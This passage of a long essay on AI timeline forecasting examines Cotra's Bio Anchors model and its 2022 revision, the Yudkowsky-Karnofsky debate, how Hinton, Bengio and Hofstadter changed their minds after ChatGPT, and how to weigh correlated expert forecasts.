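Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI. Her estimates of spending and prices were close. But she had expected effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had based it mainly on one paper about image recognition and then lowered it, and she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other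 main part of the model. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which includes AI speeding up AI research, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander had missed this sensitivity in 2022 because he changed several inputs at once. He combined faster progress in algorithms with a slower fall in prices, and these partly cancelled out. The median moved only to about 2065, so he concluded that the changes didn't do much.

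Even the corrected date estimates only when training will become affordable. Cotra warned that in the short term, a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval could delay transformative AI even if somebody could pay for the computation. In the long term, she expected her model to be too pessimistic, because people would probably find another way to develop transformative AI.

### Criticisms and replies

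Yudkowsky thought that the method would fail whatever numbers went into it. He argued that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expected them to use computation just as differently. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that computation has a better record than power as a guide to AI progress. AI had improved as developers used more computation, and seemed to reach insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of it. Such comparisons are loose. Cotra thought DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee, but Alexander reasonably asked what kind of ability she was comparing.

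Yudkowsky also denied that better algorithms simply reduce the computation needed for a task at a steady rate. If they did, he argued, the methods of 2006 should match the AI of 2021 when given about 50 times the computing power, and he thought this was plainly false. Evidence from chess partly supports each side. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, calculated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to modern strength. Old methods eventually stop improving with more computation, and new ones are needed to make use of it. Carl Shulman answered that researchers usually find the new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with, so computation remains a good guide to the date.

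Karnofsky defended the model mainly as a way to estimate a rough latest date. He argued that if training a brain-sized network would work, somebody would do it once it was affordable, unless they found a cheaper way first. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work. He guessed that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has tested that exact guess, because developers also added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Large neural networks have nevertheless gone far beyond GPT-4. In early 2026 Alexander judged that methods had not undergone as large a change as Yudkowsky expected, but he thought Yudkowsky had been right that 2050 was too late.

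Platt's law is a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that forecasters pick whatever sounds reasonable. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule poorly, and that "a few decades" may have been a good answer for several decades. Karnofsky added that even Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by about 2010 looked impressive when judged against Karnofsky's own median of about 2060. That reply is weak because it judges the old forecasts by a date that is itself in dispute.

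### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The increase in probability triples the odds, which implies a likelihood ratio of three for everything she had seen and worked out since 2020.

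Her most important reason was a lower threshold. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, but automation made AI research ten times faster, the work would take one year. Programming also looked easier for AI to learn than other sciences, because developers could train it on huge amounts of code, which cont
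ains much of the reasoning behind it.

She had also assumed that transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which favoured long horizons. An AI that mostly writes code would not need to learn so efficiently, so she gave more weight to short horizons. In the one-anchor calculation, lowering the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁰ operations brings the date forward from 2040 to about 2032. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, which brings the date forward by another two and a half years.

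New results had less effect on Cotra's forecast. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but she had already given that an 80% chance. Models had also progressed faster on some tests than forecasters predicted. Hoffmann's finding that models need more data pushed her toward longer timelines. She had set the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so more data meant more computing power to train it. A reader objected that the finding should shorten timelines, because it showed how to reach a given loss with less computing power. Both are correct on their own assumptions, because Cotra held the network's size constant and the reader held its performance constant.

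Much of the revision therefore came from rethinking what transformative AI requires, and the dates 2050 and 2040 refer to slightly different milestones. Another reader challenged the lower threshold, arguing that a shortage of computation limits AI research at least as much as a shortage of researchers, in which case automated researchers would speed it up less than Cotra supposed. She expected her numbers to remain volatile, and revised them again in 2026. She also worried about bias in both directions, because a large revision would make her earlier judgment look bad, but most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon.

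One of her reasons for caution was that companies had found surprisingly few valuable uses for language models, which she took as a sign that the models might be less impressive than they looked. This reason soon became outdated, as OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later.

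## 2022 to 2023: why Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Geoffrey Hinton had been working on neural networks for fifty years. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled starting there as a graduate student in 1972, when almost everyone told him neural networks were a waste of time. His adviser pressed him to work on programs that apply rules to symbols instead, and Hinton kept asking for another six months. He always believed in neural networks but did not expect them to match the brain soon.

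In May 2023 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports that he had thought AI might need up to a century to become superintelligent. The two estimates may refer to different milestones, since he often uses "smarter than us" and "superintelligent" without defining either.

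Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him as saying that week that he had "suddenly switched" his views and that the models were "very close" to being more intelligent than people. But he told the BBC, "Right now, they're not more intelligent than us ..." according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter announced similar changes of mind that year. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still thought superintelligence was decades away.

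Hinton based his old forecast on the belief that "the brain was a whole lot better than the AI we had," as Analytics India Magazine quotes him in *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years*. He expected models to improve as researchers made them more like the brain. If that was right, human-level AI had to wait until somebody discovered how the brain learns, and nobody could say when that would happen.

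### What prompted the change

Hinton and his interviewers give several reasons why he changed his mind. According to Fortune (2024), he became alarmed when a chatbot correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny. A new joke is a good test because the model cannot have read an explanation of it.

Google had reported the same ability in April 2022 for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. In one test joke, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU team because the whale can communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that TPUs are Google's chips for deep learning, and that a pod can be a group of TPUs or a group of whales. But in 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found that ChatGPT, though it could explain most of the jokes it frequently told, sometimes made up explanations for sentences that contained no joke.

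Noema dates Hinton's "epiphany" to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Hinton has given a more technical reason in an interview quoted in the online notes *Geoffrey Hinton*. He says he "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital" while trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power.

Companies had been training networks on many machines at once for about ten years, so everyone in the field already knew the advantage of doing so. But the resulting models had become much more capable, and Hinton's analog research gave him a reason to think that this progress came from a lasting advantage over brains.

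### Mortal computation

A digital computer uses a lot of energy to keep each of its components at a definite 0 or 1, so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. Hinton calls a network that runs on such a computer immortal. Its weights are a list of numbers, so if a chip fails, its owner can load them onto another chip and the network will work exactly as before.

Analog hardware could do the same work with much less energy. If a voltage represents an input and a resistor's conductance represents a weight, the current through the resistor is their product. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so a few resistors joined to one wire can do most of the computation of a unit in a neural network. But no two resistors are exactly alike, so the network must learn weights that suit its own components, and those weights would not work properly in any other device.

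Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. He explains in the abstract for a May 2023 lecture (*Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023) that a younger analog computer could learn from an older one only by copying its outputs, which is slow. Brains have the same problem. No connection in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's, so a teacher cannot copy connection strengths into a student's brain and has to convey knowledge by talking.

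An analog computer would also need a new way to learn. Digital networks learn by backpropagation, which Hinton helped to introduce in the 1980s. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find the effect of every weight in a single pass. Changing each weight slightly to see whether the error falls would take a billion trials for each small improvement in a network with a billion weights. But backpropagation requires an exact description of what each unit does, which nobody has for an analog device full of slightly different parts. Most neuroscientists also doubt that brains use backpropagation in this form.

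Hinton spent years looking for a learning method that a brain could use. In late 2022 he published the forward-forward algorithm, which needs no backward pass. The network receives real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fakes. The algorithm performed nearly as well as backpropagation on small problems such as recognising handwritten digits, but he had not shown that it could train large models. In the May 2023 abstract, he wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

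Hinton concluded that large digital models are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. If so, AI researchers do not have to discover the brain's method first, which removes the main reason for his long timeline. But his failure to find a better method is only weak evidence that the brain lacks one, and brains can learn from far fewer examples than language models need.

### How copies pool what they learn

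Identical digital copies of a network can learn from different data and combine what they have learned. Suppose two copies start with the same two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. The first copy trains on medical text, which would raise the first weight by 0.04 and leave the second unchanged. The second copy trains on legal text, which would lower the second weight by 0.06 and leave the first unchanged. The average changes are +0.02 and −0.03, so both copies update their weights to 0.52 and 0.17. Each copy has now learned from both texts, although it has processed only one.

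For n copies, the rule is

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / n

This works because the error on all the data is the average of the errors on equal parts of it. So the change that best reduces the total error is the average of the changes that best reduce the error on each part. If the copies exchange changes after every step, the result is the same as if one model had processed everything. If they train separately for too long, their weights drift apart and averaging works less well. Brains cannot do this, because averaging makes sense only if a given weight has the same function in every copy.

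In a BBC interview reported by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared copies of an AI model to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Ten trillion tokens of training text is about 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. If 10,000 people divided up the text, they could finish in under six years, but each would know only a ten-thousandth of it. Copies of a model could divide it up the same way, and each would end up with what all 10,000 had learned.

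People share knowledge mainly through language, and Hinton often says that a sentence carries about 100 bits. Claude Shannon's 1951 measurements support this. He found that each letter of English carries about one bit of information, because a reader can often guess what comes next, and a typical sentence has about 100 letters. When copies of a network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, share a full set of changes, they exchange 16 trillion bits. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would take about 25,000 years to say that much.

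This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because most of those bits are redundant. Engineers have compressed the changes several hundredfold with little harm to training. If 500-fold compression loses nothing important, one exchange still equals about 50 years of talking, or roughly 300 million sentences. The abstract of the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture in June 2025 describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing, which is a cautious estimate by this calculation.

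But a bit in a sentence can matter much more than a bit in a weight change. The short message "The bridge is out" can completely change a driver's plans because the driver already knows about bridges. A weight change usually adjusts a model only slightly, and the model needs a great many of them to learn anything.

Hinton also tends to describe the sharing as more immediate than it is in most products. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he says in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. This is true of copies of a model during training. Developers normally fix the weights before releasing a model, so a chatbot that learns something in one conversation does not pass it on to copies talking to other people. A company can train later models on records of those conversations, but the sharing then takes weeks or months.

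### Connections and knowledge

Hinton also compared the number of connections in a brain and in a model. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, he said that GPT-4 has "thousands of times more knowledge in about 2% of the weights". Two percent of a brain with 100 trillion connections is 2 trillion, close to outside estimates of GPT-4's size, which OpenAI has not published. If GPT-4 holds 1,000 times as much knowledge as a person in a fiftieth of the connections, it stores 50,000 times as much per connection. He took the comparison as a sign that backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain does.

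The comparison covers only knowledge that people can put into words. The connections in a person's brain also store how to walk and what thousands of faces look like, and nobody knows how many connections that takes.

Brains and models also face different learning problems. An eighty-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person has about 40,000 connections for every second of experience. GPT-4 probably had several tokens of training text for every weight. Its training had to fit a huge amount of experience into limited storage, while a brain has plenty of storage and must learn as much as possible from very little experience. The 2% figure is good evidence that backpropagation is excellent at fitting experience into limited storage, but it does not show that backpropagation would do well at learning from very little experience.

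### His dated forecasts

The argument about copies doesn't imply a particular date. Hinton's dates are guesses, and the table gives them in his own words where a quotation exists.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast | Years implied | Real revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | AI smarter than people | "30 to 50 years or even longer away" | 2053 to 2073 or later, counting from 2023 | Starting point |
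| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | "it may be 20 years or less" | By 2043 | Yes |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 | Yes, part of the same change |
| February 2024 | AI smarter than people | "maybe in the next 20 years, I'd say with a probability of 0.5" | 50% by 2044 | No, but it adds a probability |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years (paraphrase) | 2029 to 2044 | No |
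| April 2025 | Superintelligence | "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less" | By 2035 | Probably |
| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade (paraphrase) | By 2036 | New milestone |
| May 2026 | AI comparable to Einstein | "if you think about the next 20 years" | By 2046 | New milestone |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Closer than he ever believed (paraphrase) | None | Shorter, but by an unknown amount |

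Hinton's forecast changed a lot in spring 2023. He gave no probability for his old view, but for illustration, someone who expects AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years or more might give it a 10% chance of happening within 20. Moving from 10% to the 50% he stated in 2024 multiplies the odds by nine, which implies a likelihood ratio of nine for his evidence.

The Romanes forecast was no shorter than Hinton's earlier "5 to 20 years", although Analytics India Magazine presented it as a shorter timeline. If the earlier forecast had meant an even chance that AI would surpass people by year 20, he was repeating himself a year later. If it had meant a 90% chance, he had become less confident that this would happen soon. In the same sentence as the Romanes forecast, he said that AI would probably be much smarter than people within a hundred years, so the 20 years did not refer to a machine far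 beyond human ability.

Hinton's April 2025 range of "4 to 19 years" was one year later in calendar terms than his May 2023 range, which would by then have been 3 to 18 years. PPC Land nevertheless called it a significant acceleration. His remark in the same interview about "10 years or less" is better evidence of a revision. If a "good chance" means at least 50%, his median moved from 2044 to 2035 or earlier. He said that AI had developed faster than he expected, and pointed to agents that can act in the world and to models that reason step by step. In December 2025 he again said that progress had been faster than he thought, especially in reasoning (Ma, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). He gave no new date for superintelligence.

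Hinton made his forecast about mathematics in a conversation at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, paraphrases him as predicting that AI will surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Hinton expected AI to take longer to match Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years". If superintelligence must exceed Einstein at physics, his 20-year estimate for matching Einstein is hard to reconcile with his "good chance" of superintelligence by 2035, though the wording is loose enough that both could be true.

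The several shorter periods that news reports attributed to Hinton in autumn 2026 concerned preparing for and managing AI's risks, not when AI would surpass human intelligence. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes an October interview in which he said that there might be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety tests. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that he told *The Guardian* in November that people would discover within a decade, if not sooner, whether they could manage AI's risks.

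According to the headline of *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a Danish newspaper article, Hinton warns that AI will kill people in three years. But at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that week, another speaker, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, talked about three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" in that time. It reports only that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

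### Objections and replies

Children need far less data than AI models do, which is strange if digital learning is so much better. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, and a model trained on 7.5 trillion has processed 75,000 times as many. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model, because both can pick up a new task from a few examples. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can follow examples in its input but usually loses them when the conversation ends, while a person can remember the lesson for years.

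Pooling is a better answer. If 10,000 copies divide up the 7.5 trillion words, each processes only about seven or eight times as many as the child. A company does not need its models to learn efficiently if it has plenty of data and can run thousands of copies. Running more copies does not help where data are scarce. There are trillions of words of text, but few complete records of how someone ran a laboratory for ten years.

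Hinton has more recently replied that models can produce their own training signal. AlphaGo began by imitating expert players, and later versions became much stronger by playing against themselves. At the Sana summit, he argued that language models could do something similar with their beliefs. A model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and training can then reduce the inconsistency. He thinks this will let models get "hugely smarter without a lot more data".

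However, a contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a model's answers imply both that a museum opens every day and that it closes on Tuesdays. The model can detect the conflict, but somebody has to check the museum's opening hours to settle it. If training favours whichever claim the model rates as more probable, the model may become consistent but wrong. The method should work best in mathematics, where a program can check each proof, and Hinton's forecast for mathematics relies on this. His argument gives less reason to expect the same progress in medicine or politics.

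A second objection is that sharing knowledge is not the same as reasoning. A library holds far more facts than any person but cannot solve problems. Copies of a model that pool everything they read might likewise hold many facts without being able to reason.

Hinton answered this in the April 2025 interview. Earlier language models produced their answers one word at a time without working through intermediate steps first. Newer ones write out those steps and base what they write next on them. He said that researchers who had claimed neural networks could not reason were "just utterly wrong". This reply does not depend on weight sharing. The models learn to reason mostly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, though developers also use many copies of a model to generate and score the attempts.

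Broad knowledge can also help with reasoning. At the Sana summit, Hinton was delighted that an AI had just solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it. Few mathematicians know every branch well enough to notice such a connection.

In the October 2026 interview, Hinton said that after he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, work that used to take about a week. According to Huxiu, choosing the question and judging what the results meant still depended on his decades of experience.

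At the Sana summit, Hinton called AI systems a new kind of being. Gary Marcus later objected that they are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Marcus's objection, like Searle's, does not limit what machines can do, so it does not undermine the forecast, although Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right.

The radiology forecast is a more direct test of Hinton's judgment. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could gain much more experience than any doctor. He made almost the same argument in 2023, when he said that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that one who had seen a thousand would miss.

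Hospitals still need radiologists. According to *The New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. AI programs learned to detect certain conditions in certain kinds of scan, but often did worse at hospitals whose images they had not trained on. Radiologists also advise other doctors, compare scans with a patient's history and decide which scans to take.

Hinton has since admitted that he was wrong. According to a machine-written profile accompanying the transcript of *03.31.2017-Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017), he explained that he did not fully understand what radiologists do, and that demand for healthcare is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it becomes cheaper or easier to get. For example, if AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and doctors then order 2.2 times as many, hospitals need 10% more radiologists.

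Those explanations account for the jobs, but not for his claim about ability. He had expected networks to outperform radiologists at reading scans by 2021, and in general they did not. This was a narrow task with plenty of labelled images, so the failure is a good reason to doubt the early end of his ranges. But language models improved faster than he predicted between 2023 and 2025, so his forecasts seem prone to large errors in both directions. He now compares predicting more than a few years ahead to "looking into fog".

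## 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Douglas Hofstadter and how much a change of mind proves

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. In August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he put it at 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. Hinton had revised his forecast to the same range a few months earlier. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. In June 2023 he said it might take five years or twenty, but that he had no idea.

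### Bengio's revision

Bengio gave his old and new forecasts three times that summer: in the blog post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023), and in the August post.

| Date | Milestone | Old forecast | New forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Superhuman AI, which outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks" | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
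| July 2023 | AI that equals or beats people on most cognitive tasks | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades | Not given |
| August 2023 | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | 90% |

Hinton and Bengio both gave a range of "5 to 20 years", but their forecasts were very different. Hinton had offered the range without much confidence, and in 2024 he gave AI only an even chance of surpassing people within 20 years. Bengio put 90% on it. If he divided the remaining 10% equally between earlier and later dates, he gave human-level AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2043.

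Bengio's ranges also moved further than the evidence can easily explain. Suppose he was as confident in his old range of 20 to 100 years as in his new one, at 95%. His probability of superhuman AI within 20 years then rose from 2.5% to 97.5%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1,521. Even if he was only 80% confident in the old range, the ratio is 351. ChatGPT surprised many experts, but it is hard to believe that its appearance was hundreds of times more likely if superhuman AI was less than 20 years away than if it was further off. At least one of the two ranges was probably too narrow.

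When ChatGPT came out, Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected so soon. He still thought it lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and more or better data rather than a new design principle. Bengio had also spent over two years on a new training method that might supply the missing reasoning. He thought that if scale had already narrowed the gap and researchers had ideas for closing the rest, human-level AI could be only a few years away.

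In the FAQ, Bengio considered the objection that researchers often reach the top of one mountain only to discover another behind it. He answered "Very true" and said that nobody could know whether a major obstacle remained, but he argued that the danger was serious enough to prepare for anyway. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not support a 95% interval that ends at 20 years. Someone who cannot tell whether a major obstacle remains should give later dates a probability of more than 2.5%.

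Bengio explains his earlier resistance mostly in terms of AI's dangers rather than its timing. He had read Stuart Russell's book on the risks of advanced AI before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but carried on "looking the other way". This was easier while he believed that human-level AI was very distant, because the risks could wait. Accepting a shorter timeline meant asking whether his life's work might do harm. According to TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he called his earlier attitude "motivated reasoning".

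On 22 October 2025, Bengio (2025) wrote on social media that the most advanced AI "could reach or surpass human level within just a few years". That suggests about 2028, the early end of his 2023 range, so the post does not show that he had changed his forecast again. Other figures attributed to him are about harm. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, gives ten years for the risk of extinction, and The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* gives five to ten for major risks. These are not forecasts of human-level AI, because Bengio thinks AI could be catastrophic without beating people at everything.

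### Hofstadter's revision

Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind can arise from mindless parts. The sentence G in Gödel's proof refers to itself. Hofstadter thinks a brain does something similar when it represents itself, and that this "strange loop" is what people mean by "I". Unlike Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not computers, Hofstadter used it to explain how a physical system could have a self, and he always accepted that a machine might have one.

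In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter recalls learning to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. AI seemed to him the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly. He expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and he never imagined they would overtake it.

The results Hofstadter lists are Deep Blue's victory at chess, the Go programs, better machine translation, and chatbots that answered hard questions and wrote poetry. In 1979 he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Progress in language mattered to him because he holds that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. In 2018 he wrote that Google Translate "doesn't even know that words stand for things", as the columnist David Brooks recalls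 in *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'*. By 2023 chatbots used words so coherently that he felt he had to accept that their words had meaning, and therefore that the chatbots had ideas, did some thinking and had some degree of consciousness.

He was also astonished that a language model's signals travel through its layers in only one direction, because he had believed that deep thought needed loops. But his theory may have held up better than he thought. Readers who commented on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post of extracts from the interview, pointed out that a model adds each token it produces to its input and then runs again. This is a loop, rather like a person thinking by writing notes and rereading them, and models that reason step by step rely on it heavily. The chatbots disproved his belief that such systems were centuries away, but they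 do not show that thought is possible without loops.

Hofstadter's change of mind was also slower than the 2023 headlines suggested. In 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he changed the year to 2093 a few years later and now wondered about 2033. These titles are not forecasts, and he declined to give a time frame, but he moved the date 400 years closer long before language models could hold a conversation. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was "terrified" by AI. Yet as late as 2022 he published an article in *The Economist* mocking GPT-3's answers to nonsensical questions.

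Hofstadter did not concede that the chatbots of 2023 were already smarter than people. He mentioned a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. Days after the interview appeared, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about a text GPT-4 had written in his name. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom" and warned against trusting systems whose only experience is of text. He later told a reader, in a letter Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, that chatbots' excited talk about their own consciousness contained nothing resembling genuine thinking.

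The letter is hard to reconcile with his remark that chatbots think to some degree, unless the letter referred only to the passages the reader had sent. Neither the letter nor Searle's argument affects forecasts of what machines can do.

### How their reasons differ

Bengio's argument leads to a rough date. He names what AI still lacks, points to how fast the gap has narrowed and estimates how long the rest will take. The argument fails if progress slows or if AI also lacks something he hasn't named.

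Hofstadter had said "hundreds of years" because he expected machines to need something like the brain's complexity. When much simpler systems did things he had thought required a mind, he lost that reason, but he had no argument for a new date. A forecaster in that position should spread the probability much more widely, including over early dates, and "five years, twenty years, no idea" fairly describes such a forecast.

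Bengio also disagreed with Hinton about what remained to be done. He told the senators that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while Bengio and Yann LeCun thought that parts of reasoning were still missing. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all thought the date had moved much closer, but for different reasons.

### Why three changes of mind can count as one

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were all reacting to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or both. Suppose a chatbot as good as these had an 80% chance of appearing by 2023 if human-level AI is near, and a 40% chance if it is far off. Suppose also that each man had a 50% chance of changing his mind if such a chatbot appeared, and no chance otherwise.

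| Event | Out of 1,000 futures where AI is near | Out of 1,000 where it is far off | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot appears | 800 | 400 | 2 |
| Bengio changes his mind | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| All three change their minds | 100 | 50 | 2 |

Someone who starts at 20% should move to 33% after hearing that Bengio changed his mind, and stay there after hearing about the other two. Treating the three as independent witnesses would multiply the odds by eight and give 67%. Anyone who has already tried the chatbot and taken it into account should not change their estimate, because in this example the experts only report that the chatbot exists.

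Real experts add more than that, since they may understand better what a chatbot's performance implies. But they can also share mistakes. If n experts each forecast a date, their typical error is s years and the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If each expert's forecast is typically off by 15 years (s = 15) and the experts' errors are unrelated (r = 0), the average of three forecasts is typically off by about 9 years, and the average of 100 by 1.5. If the errors are strongly correlated (r = 0.8), increasing the number of experts from three to 100 only reduces the typical error from about 14 years to 13.4.

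The three also influenced each other. Hinton's May 2023 lecture gave Bengio the argument that digital systems would surpass the human level once they reached it, and Hofstadter brought up an interview with Hinton. Bengio told the senators that LeCun shared his shorter timeline, although LeCun was publicly saying that superintelligence was decades away. The same caution applies to the mathematicians and computer scientists who revised their views together after the proofs of autumn 2026.

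### Cost, publicity and expertise

A skeptic who comes to believe that human-level AI is near provides stronger evidence than someone who always believed it. Suppose a stubborn skeptic would announce this change of mind in 40% of futures where human-level AI is near and 5% of those where it is far off, while an enthusiast would say it is near in 95% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The skeptic's announcement multiplies the odds that it is near by eight, and the enthusiast's multiplies them by only about 1.2. By the same reasoning, an enthusiast who switches to later dates also deserves attention, because the switch divides those odds by four.

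Changing their minds was hard for both Bengio and Hofstadter. Bengio had to question the value of his career, and Hofstadter said that the collapse of his core beliefs was traumatic and had left him depressed. This is good evidence that they were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right. The size of their revisions also overstates how much new evidence appeared in 2023. If motivated reasoning had made Bengio's old forecast too distant, part of his revision corrected that earlier mistake, and Hofstadter had been worrying since the 1990s. Bengio now leads LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, so his warnings no longer conflict with his professional position and are weaker evidence of sincerity than his original change of mind.

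Publicity makes conversions look more common than they are. If there are 100 prominent skeptics and each has a 3% chance of switching to an early forecast in a given year for purely personal reasons, the chance of at least three switches is 58%. Newspapers will report those switches and ignore the skeptics who didn't change their minds. The Decoder cited a 2023 tally by *IEEE Spectrum* in which eight of 22 leading experts thought that the language models of the time could lead to AGI. That tally is a better guide to expert opinion than a list of converts, though 22 people is a small sample.

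Reporters also simplify what researchers who change their minds say. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said this, only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated the word "lost" and added that he had expressed regret over his life's work. The Decoder placed Hofstadter "on the side of the AI doomers" because of an interview in which he said he did not know whether AI would destroy humanity.

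Finally, knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing when they will reach a given level. Bengio was just as much of an expert when he gave his earlier estimate of 20 to 100 years. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and seeing how they turn out, which nobody can do with twenty-year forecasts of a single event. Bengio acknowledges that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments, and that here they have to reason more like social scientists.

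Bengio's expertise counts for more on the narrower question of what the models lacked and how soon researchers might add it. In 2023 he thought better reasoning could be only a few years away. In September 2024, thirteen months after his August post, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. He was right that the gap could narrow quickly, though OpenAI used a different method from his.

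## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

News reports about famous researchers who changed their minds leave out those who did not. Surveys reduce this problem by asking hundreds or thousands of researchers the same questions, whatever their views. The typical forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. The same surveys show that a small change in a question's wording can shift the forecast by decades.

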